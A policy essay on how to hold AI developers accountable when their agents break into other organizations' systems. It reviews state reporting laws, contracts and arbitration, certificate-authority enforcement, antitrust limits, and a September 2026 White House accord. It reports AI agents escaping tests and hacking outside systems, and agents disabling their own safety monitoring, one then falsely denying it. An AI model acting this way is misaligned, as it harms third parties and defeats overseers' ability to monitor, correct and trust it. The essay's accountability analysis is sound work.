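Three American states have laws requiring the largest AI developers to report on themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours under New York's law.

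These deadlines are useful only if an attack on a rival counts as an incident, and in California it usually would not. The law covers cases where someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or where a developer loses control of a model, but only if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. NotPetya would have passed that threshold if an AI model had caused it, but the intrusion at Hugging Face would not.

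The remaining category comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability, which was not quite a test of deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but the same problem, because legislators amended it to follow California's law closely.

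Even if a developer files a report, the victim might not see it. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and plans to publish only anonymized summaries. Competitors cannot sue under SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than a company might gain from stolen research. The law's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful, because an employee who knows that agents are getting out can warn the state without waiting for the company.

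Illinois goes further with what is, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's logs might well find that its agents had entered someone else's systems. But auditors tend to look for what the law covers, and these laws mainly cover whether a developer manages catastrophic risks as it said it would. They could easily miss an agent that quietly read a competitor's price list.

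Legislators could fix much of this by adding one more category, covering any access by a developer's agent to another company's system without permission, and requiring the developer to tell that company. American states already require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. That duty falls on the company that lost the data, since nobody expects the intruder to report the breach. An AI developer whose agents have escaped may be willing to tell the affected company, and a legal deadline would make it harder to delay.

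### Binding a group by contract

A supplier's quickest remedy is to suspend the customer. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of terms that forbid customers from building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute ended within days without going to court.

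Suspension does not compensate the victim, who may also want to sue. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from public profiles, suggests that contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. An appeals court held that the hacking law probably did not cover pages anyone could read. In 2022, however, a district judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. Contract claims have limits too. In 2024 another judge in the same district dismissed X's claims over the copying of public posts, partly because X was trying to control by contract material that copyright law left to X's users.

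The amount of the loss is often the hardest thing to prove, but a contract can fix it in advance. X's terms, for example, set a charge of $15,000 for every million posts collected beyond the daily limit. American courts enforce such clauses when the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not when it is a punishment. Companies could therefore enforce a sum that covers investigating a break-in and replacing every password, but not the billions needed to deter the theft of a model's weights.

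Terms of service also bind only the people who accept them. Amazon's customers accepted its conditions, but Perplexity can argue that it didn't accept them just by building the browser those customers use. It would be better for AI companies to sign the same contract before anything goes wrong.

Disputes over internet addresses show how this could work. Since 1999, anyone who registers a name ending in .com has had to accept a procedure for complaints from trademark owners. A complainant must show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel usually decides on written evidence within a few months, for a fee that starts at $1,500. The procedure works because the company that the holder registered the name through can transfer it without the holder's cooperation. It does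 so if the complainant wins, unless the holder goes to court within ten business days. Panels have decided tens of thousands of these cases, many of them between parties in different countries.

AI companies have no equivalent of an address that somebody else can transfer, but a deposit could serve the same purpose:

Each member deposits money, in proportion to its revenue, with a bank that none of the members controls. A member that suspects another member's agent of breaking the rule sends its evidence to an arbitrator from outside the industry. Within three days, the arbitrator may order the accused member to stop the agents involved and preserve its records. Within 60 days, the arbitrator decides whether that member broke the rule. If it did, the arbitrator awards damages on an agreed scale, and the bank pays them from that member's deposit. A member that reports its own breach to the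 victim within two days pays half the damages. The arbitrator publishes the decision, and each member decides for itself whether to keep dealing with the rule-breaker.

The discount for confessing comes from cartel law. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. They propose similar leniency for AI agents, with larger benefits for earlier reports. The incentive to confess would be weaker here than in a cartel, where each member fears that another will confess first. A company whose agent has escaped has no accomplices, so it has to fear only that the victim will trace the agent or that an employee will talk.

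The contract would do nothing about a company that refuses to sign. It would also need a way to deal with repeated breaches, since a rich member could treat the deposit as a running cost. Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion that a platform could use: restricting an agent to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, removing it for a fixed period, and barring it permanently. A marketplace could apply these levels to an operator only if the marketplace controls something the operator needs.

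### How browsers punish certificate issuers

Browser makers run the most effective private enforcement on the internet. They police certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates a browser uses to check that it has reached the real website of, say, a bank. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, and its browser shows a full-page warning when a site's certificate comes from anyone else. If browser makers stop trusting an authority, its certificates become almost worthless to websites.

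Symantec was one of the largest certificate issuers. Google said that Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of those in valid use in early 2015. That year Google found that Symantec's staff had issued test certificates for Google's web addresses without permission, and in 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates. Google's engineers put the number issued without proper checks at 30,000 or more. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to 127. Google still withdrew trust, in stages to give websites time to find another supplier, and by October 2018 Chrome rejected all of Symantec's old certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

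Entrust's failures were less dramatic. In early 2024 it issued more than 20,000 certificates with a technical error and took longer to cancel them than the few days the rules allowed. It argued that cancelling them quickly would disrupt its customers. In June, Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, followed. Entrust sold its public certificate business the next year.

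No court took part in either case, and the browser makers did not have to prove intent. They had good evidence, because authorities must list new certificates in public logs and publish an explanation when something goes wrong. The rules were also specific enough to check easily, such as whether a certificate contains a required field. The authority cannot refuse the penalty, because it is a change in the browser's own software.

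### A rule with nobody behind it

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed it in 1994, and the major search engines adopted it because they needed websites' goodwill. It became an official internet standard in 2022. According to the standard, the rules are not a form of access authorization, so a crawler can ignore them and read the page. In 2025 a federal judge in New York compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

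Compliance has fallen as AI companies have sent out more crawlers. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, but independent researchers also found compliance problems. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

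By the same figures, most requests obeyed a rule with no penalty, which is better than many people would expect. But agents may obey less often than crawlers. OpenAI and Perplexity both say that robots.txt may not apply when one of their programs visits a page at a user's request, and a company can describe most of its agent's visits that way.

### Who could do the same for agents

Cloudflare has already tried to enforce rules for bots. Its network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, and it keeps a list of "verified" bots that its customers can let through. In August 2025 it reported that it had created new websites, told all bots to stay out, then asked Perplexity's search engine about the sites and got detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another crawler visited them disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare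 then removed Perplexity from the list and began blocking the disguised traffic.

Perplexity replied that much of this traffic came from an unrelated service and that Cloudflare could not distinguish a crawler from an assistant fetching a page for a user. Outsiders had no public log against which to check these claims. A month earlier, Cloudflare had begun offering websites a way to charge AI crawlers, so it had a commercial reason to be strict. Cloudflare was a quick and powerful enforcer, but it lacked the public evidence that made the browsers' decisions persuasive.

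Cloud providers could do more harm to a rule-breaker, because an agent cannot run without computers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 with about a day's notice, and a judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. A cloud provider would find it much harder to do this to a leading AI developer, because it would lose billions of dollars in revenue, whereas Google lost nothing when it stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

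Marketplaces, app stores and payment companies are probably better placed to enforce the rule. They deal with many operators, lose little by suspending one, and can require reliable identifiers before admitting them. They could not enforce it against an agent that breaks in through a flaw in somebody's server, because that agent does not need their services.

A company with the power to exclude agents can also use it against competitors that have done nothing wrong. When Amazon blocked Muse, it had shopping assistants of its own. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes one of them, "Buy For Me", which buys products from other companies' websites. In the year it began testing this feature, Amazon added bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to those disallowed in its robots.txt file. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ.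 Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon in the appeals court of using exclusion to stifle rivals. Amazon can answer that it has real security concerns. Both motives may be present, and an outsider who sees only a blocked agent cannot tell which mattered more.

AI developers can do the same. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding startup, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He didn't accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. Suppliers are usually free to choose their customers, but a startup that depends on one supplier has reason to be nervous about letting that supplier enforce a code of conduct as well.

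A gatekeeper that enforces the rule should therefore apply it equally to its own agents, publish its evidence, and let an outsider review a decision within days. Browser makers meet the first two conditions fairly well. Google, for example, also runs a certificate authority, which has to use the same public logs as every other authority.

### What competitors may agree to do together

Rivals that write and enforce rules together may break the law. In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their work. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941. It held that even if copying were illegal, the designers could not combine to punish it, because that was a job for the courts. AI developers that jointly refused to supply any company they suspected of distillation would run a similar legal risk.

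Later decisions give groups more room to exclude a member. In 1985 the Court considered a buying cooperative of office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that the expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the member showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. Ten small startups could probably expel an eleventh from a scheme for sharing warnings. If the three or four developers of the strongest models jointly cut off a competitor, a court would look much harder at their reasons.

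The draft contract tries to stay within this limit by having an arbitrator from outside the industry decide whether a member broke the rule, then letting each company choose alone whether to keep dealing with that member. Browser makers also make their own decisions about a certificate authority, though they rely on much of the same evidence. Making deposits proportional to revenue avoids another objection, that large companies set an entry fee small ones could not afford. The rule should cover intrusion, sabotage and similar conduct, but not prices or product plans.

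Sharing evidence of attacks carries less antitrust risk. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement should cover sharing information about stolen keys and network addresses, but it would not cover a meeting where competitors discussed how many computers each planned to buy.

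### Companies under different governments

Everything so far has assumed that a court is available. A supplier that suspends a customer unfairly can be taken to court, and so can a member that will not pay an arbitrator's award. An American company and a Chinese one largely lack such a court for disputes between them, so the problem begins to resemble cyber diplomacy again.

An American victim can sue a Chinese developer in California and may win by default if the developer never appears. To collect, the victim can use the American court to reach any money or customers the developer has in the United States. Otherwise it has to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty between the two countries requires that court to do so. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, but that dispute was over a share sale, and a case about stolen AI research would be far more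 political. Chinese companies that accuse an American developer would have similar trouble.

Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 states agree to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with limited exceptions such as conflict with public policy. The draft contract could therefore bind a Chinese member more firmly than an American court could. But the company has to sign the contract in its own name. A company that buys access through thousands of false accounts will say that it never agreed to arbitrate.

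When no court can enforce a rule, those who control access to a market sometimes can. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an obsolete security method and had concealed its purchase of an Israeli competitor. The main browsers withdrew trust from both companies, and WoSign could not stop them. Idowu and colleagues give a similar example from development finance, in which the World Bank barred Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud. Neither penalty needed a local judge, because the companies wanted something that the enforcer controlled.

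US trade law offers a formal version of this. The International Trade Commission can keep out goods made with stolen trade secrets, even when the theft took place in China. In 2010 it barred a Chinese manufacturer's railway wheels on those grounds. But in 2015 an appeals court held that the Commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet. The Commission therefore could not block a Chinese company from selling online access to a model built with stolen research.

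Export controls can do much more damage. In October 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying the Chinese memory chip maker Fujian Jinhua without a licence. Days later it revealed criminal charges accusing Jinhua of conspiring to steal designs from Micron, an American competitor. American suppliers of chipmaking equipment pulled out, and Jinhua's plans for large-scale production stalled within months. UMC, a Taiwanese company facing the same charges, pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 the judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case.

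By then Jinhua had lost more than five years. The government's official reason for the export ban was a risk to American suppliers of military systems, so it did not have to prove theft. This makes export controls the fastest severe penalty available against a foreign company, and the one most likely to punish a company on evidence that a court would reject. China could impose similar penalties. In July 2018 a court in Fuzhou temporarily barred Micron's Chinese subsidiaries from selling some of its products, in a patent case that UMC and Jinhua had brought. In 2023, during a wider dispute over chips, Chinese regulators told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.

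In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments might replace some sweeping chip bans with narrower rules if they could verify how buyers used the chips. They describe six ways of checking, from security features inside the chips to protected whistleblowers, and expect the technical ones to be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for months. Such checks might reveal that a developer had trained a model on data it had promised not to use, but they would not detect a break-in, which an agent can carry out in a few days on a handful of rented machines.

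An American company that wants protection from a Chinese rival should therefore find out what that rival needs from abroad, because that need gives a contract or a gatekeeper leverage. If the rival needs nothing from abroad, the only enforcer left is the Chinese government, which by American accounts did not keep the 2015 agreement on commercial espionage for long.

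## Testing the White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised, among other things, to keep their models from hacking. Three of them had already admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems, so the accord is a fair test of whether an industry that knows it has this problem can write a rule that its members follow.

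### Four layers of control

The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes nearly in full. First, the company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.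 Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the external assessor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

American law requires something similar for the accounts of publicly traded companies. But those auditors follow published standards, investors can read their opinion, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord includes the auditors and the committee but none of these safeguards. Nobody has defined "robust", and the auditor's findings go to the board, not to the public or to anyone the company's models have harmed.

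The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They added that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. They agreed on no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing the commitments.

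### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, he argued that the signatories had their companies at stake if something went wrong and would be "policing each other". It is hard to see how they would do this, because a developer cannot inspect a rival's controls and the accord contains no procedure for complaining about them. Every report the accord requires also stays inside the company it describes.

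The best argument for the accord is that the companies could start at once. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Congress had not agreed on a law and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this kind of self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

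Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start. But Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interpreted this as a claim that the job was done.

Critics doubted that companies would police themselves against their own interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* objected to the word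 "morally", arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that corporate boardrooms are not known for it. The point about AI is irrelevant because the accord binds companies, not their models. Pascal's objection is more serious, because a promise without a penalty does not remove what a developer gains by cutting corners when its rivals do not.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Signing the accord added no restraint in those cases.

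The fourth layer might still have helped OpenAI. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed security concerns from its own staff months before the first break-ins. Under the accord, the staff who run the controls report to independent directors, so they can raise a warning with those directors if executives ignore it.

### What three signatories had disclosed

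Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during tests. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted the review that uncovered the first three (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*), and Anthropic reported the fourth in September. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing.

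OpenAI had the longest list of reported incidents. Its agents had breached at least one other company besides Hugging Face in July. Nextgov, Robles's publication, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

The case that caused the most diplomatic trouble began in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government began planning tighter rules for AI.

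More disclosures followed the signing. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

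The companies deserve credit for publishing these cases, which nobody else could easily have done. Anthropic's three intrusions came to light only because Anthropic went looking. Google, xAI and Nvidia may have had nothing to report, or they may not have looked as hard. The accord does not require any of them to search their old records.

### Scores on the five questions

The scores below run from 0 (the accord contributes nothing) to 3 (it would probably hold up against an uncooperative company). They are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by a point.

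| Question | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider tell the forbidden act from ordinary use? | 1 | "Unintended" depends on what the company meant |
| Can someone trace the act to the company? | 1 | Monitoring leaves records, but the victim has no right to them |
| Is a company better off keeping the rule? | 1 | The accord adds little cost beyond embarrassment |
| Will its agents obey? | 2 | Several groups check the controls, though nobody has said how good they must be |
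| Who enforces the rule? | 0 | Nobody |

Suppose a signatory's agent reads a competitor's private price list. The promise covers this if the company says it was an accident but, oddly, apparently not if the company ordered the break-in, because the access was then intended. Computer-crime law still forbids deliberate attacks, but the accord adds nothing to that law, even though these attacks are what rivals have most to fear.

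The companies had a reason to include the word "unintended", since they deliberately let models hack in security tests and customers pay for agents that probe the customers' own systems. A rule based on the system owner's permission would have allowed all of this without excusing an attack. "Unintended" could also refer to what the system's owner intended, in which case the accord would cover deliberate break-ins, but the accord appoints nobody to choose between the two readings.

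The promise is broader in one respect than a rule for operators, because it concerns the companies' models. It may therefore cover a customer who uses Claude to break into a third company, since Anthropic did not intend the break-in. But it does not mention distillation, lies between agents or instructions hidden on a website.

The Medicare case is the obvious test of the accord on tracing. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. But OpenAI could have reported the breach to its board committee in June and waited until September to tell Australia without breaking any promise in the accord.

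The external auditor could change the incentives more, because an auditor can find weak containment before anything escapes. In the earlier example, weak containment saved a company $200 million, and so few escapes led to punishment that it took a $4 billion punishment to outweigh the saving. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of finding the weakness. If half of such findings led to punishment, a $667 million punishment would be enough. If only one in twenty did, because the report went to a committee that preferred not to delay a product, the punishment would have to be about $6.7 billion, and the auditor would have made little difference.

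The accord does best on the agents themselves, since its four layers mostly concern whether a company can control its own models. OpenAI's October disclosures are a reason not to give it full marks, because an agent that weakens a company's monitoring also weakens the evidence that the internal team, the auditor and the directors rely on.

Nobody has the job of enforcing the accord. The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for breaking public promises about privacy, and it could try the same here. But it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left the Commission out.

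Courts may give the accord some force that its drafters did not. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face intrusion. In a future negligence case, a victim could argue that the defendant had accepted in writing that a careful developer keeps its models from hacking. That would not prove the defendant was careless, but it would weaken any claim that nobody expected such precautions.

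A good score on one question cannot make up for the 0 on enforcement, since even perfect tracing deters nobody if nothing happens afterwards.

### The accord beside the UN norms

The accord resembles the eleven norms that governments agreed in 2015 more than its signatories might like.

| Point | UN norms, 2015 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | Experts from 20 states, then every UN member | Six American companies and the US president |
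| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Conduct it targets | Damaging or impairing critical infrastructure, among other things | Hacking or accessing technical systems |
| Main qualification | The act must already violate international law | The act must be "unintended" |
| Conduct left out | Espionage | Deliberate attacks, distillation, deception |
| Duty to victims | States should answer requests for help | None |
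| Who checks | Nobody | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Follow-up | UN working groups, then a permanent forum | Regular meetings of the companies |

In both texts, the qualification protects what the parties most wanted to keep, whether that was governments' ability to spy or companies' freedom to decide what their models are for. The accord also leaves out distillation, which several of the signatories might have found awkward to discuss. These omissions help explain how six competitors could sign the same text.

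The accord clearly improves on the cyber norms in allowing inspection. The companies agreed to let an auditor examine their controls, while no major power would let an outsider examine its hacking units. The companies could accept this partly because each deals with its own auditor and no rival sees the results. Their agreement to be inspected is a useful precedent, even though the auditor has little to measure the controls against.

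The accord offers victims less than the cyber norms do. A government whose hospital is under attack can cite a norm when it asks another government for help. Hugging Face could not cite anything in the accord if the same thing happened to it again, because the signatories owe duties only to their own boards.

The accord also covers fewer of the important parties than the UN list did. Russia and China at least endorsed the UN list, but no Chinese developer signed the accord, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed the week before the signing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel may help in an emergency between governments, but on the day of the signing Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further because the United States was ahead.

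### Redrafting one promise

The sentence about hacking could do much more if it described the act and said what happens next:

> Each company will ensure that no agent it runs gets past a login or other technical barrier on another organization's system, copies private data from it, or alters or interrupts it, unless that organization has given written permission. This applies whether or not the company intended the act. The company will stop any customer it finds using its models in this way. It will keep records of its agents' outside connections for six months and tell an affected organization within two days of learning of a breach. Its external auditor will publish an opinion each year on whether it kept this promise. An arbitrator from outside the industry will settle disputes, and a company that breaks the promise will pay the affected organization's costs.

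Replacing "unintended" with a test of permission would raise the first score to 3, because an outsider can check whether permission exists. It would also make every accident a breach, so Anthropic would have broken the promise four times by September 2026, and OpenAI more often. Some executives would refuse to sign a promise they expect to break. But companies accept similar terms elsewhere. For example, a haulage firm must pay for a wall its driver crushes, even if the driver meant to stop.

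The companies would lose some revenue and goodwill by stopping customers. They would sometimes suspend a legitimate security team, just as AI providers' filters blocked Hugging Face while it was investigating an attack on itself. A company would need a quick way to restore access for a customer who can show permission.

The records and the two-day notice would raise the score for tracing to 2. Storage is cheap for these companies. The larger burden is legal, because a victim's lawyers could demand the records, and a company giving early notice might admit to something it does not yet fully understand. The two days would start only when the company learned of the breach, so the notice's effect on the Medicare case would depend on when OpenAI realized what its agent had done. A company could also still lie, so the score is not 3.

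A published opinion would give the companies less privacy and less control over their own publicity. The auditor could leave out technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker, but customers and investors would still learn that a company had failed. That matters to a company selling shares. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, as Basu describes it, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

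Compensation would probably cost the least. If all 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October were break-ins, and each cost the victim $3 million to investigate and repair, OpenAI would owe $57 million. At the time of the signing, it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. Payments of this size would cover victims' costs and give the company a reason to fix small failures, but they would not deter anyone from stealing a rival's most valuable research. The score for incentives would therefore rise only to 2.

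The score for enforcement would also rise to 2. The arbitrator could bind only the six signatories, and a company could still withdraw from the accord unless the others made it sign for a fixed term. The score for the agents' obedience would stay at 2, because changing this sentence would not show engineers how to build a container that agents can't escape.

Making accidents punishable could also discourage companies from searching for them. If Anthropic had faced a penalty for each intrusion it found, it might not have gone back through its old tests. The signatories should therefore add the draft contract's discount for self-reporting. Slabe has proposed a harsher measure that would make preventable harm by AI agents a new corporate offence. This would frighten executives more than arbitration would, but it needs legislation, whereas the companies could adopt the redraft at their next meeting.

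### What the talks have produced

The companies were talking before Trump invited them. In mid-September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. He compared this to the airline industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he thought collective safety mattered more than first getting an exemption from antitrust law.

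The accord may be the main result so far, since Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted its principles themselves. The regular meetings have been less visible, and as far as public reporting shows, they had produced no common standard for containing agents by early December. An auditor would need such a standard to decide whether a company's controls were "robust".

Some cooperation has taken place in public instead. After OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on OpenAI's suggested measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game. The next day the two companies issued a joint statement on cryptography, saying they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found. Both exchanges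 suggest that these rivals can share sensitive information when they want to, though neither deals with what one company owes another after an agent breaks in.

The government's role is also unsettled. Trump said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials of that rank could certainly reach the companies' chief executives, but the accord doesn't give them the right to see the auditors' reports or a penalty to impose, and they would need both to enforce it.

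Antitrust law still limits what the companies can do together. Kitson describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a limited exemption covering data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, which is reportedly part of a defence bill. The exemption would make it safer for a victim to send the traces of an attack to every developer that might be responsible. As described, it would not clearly protect five signatories that decided together to punish the sixth.
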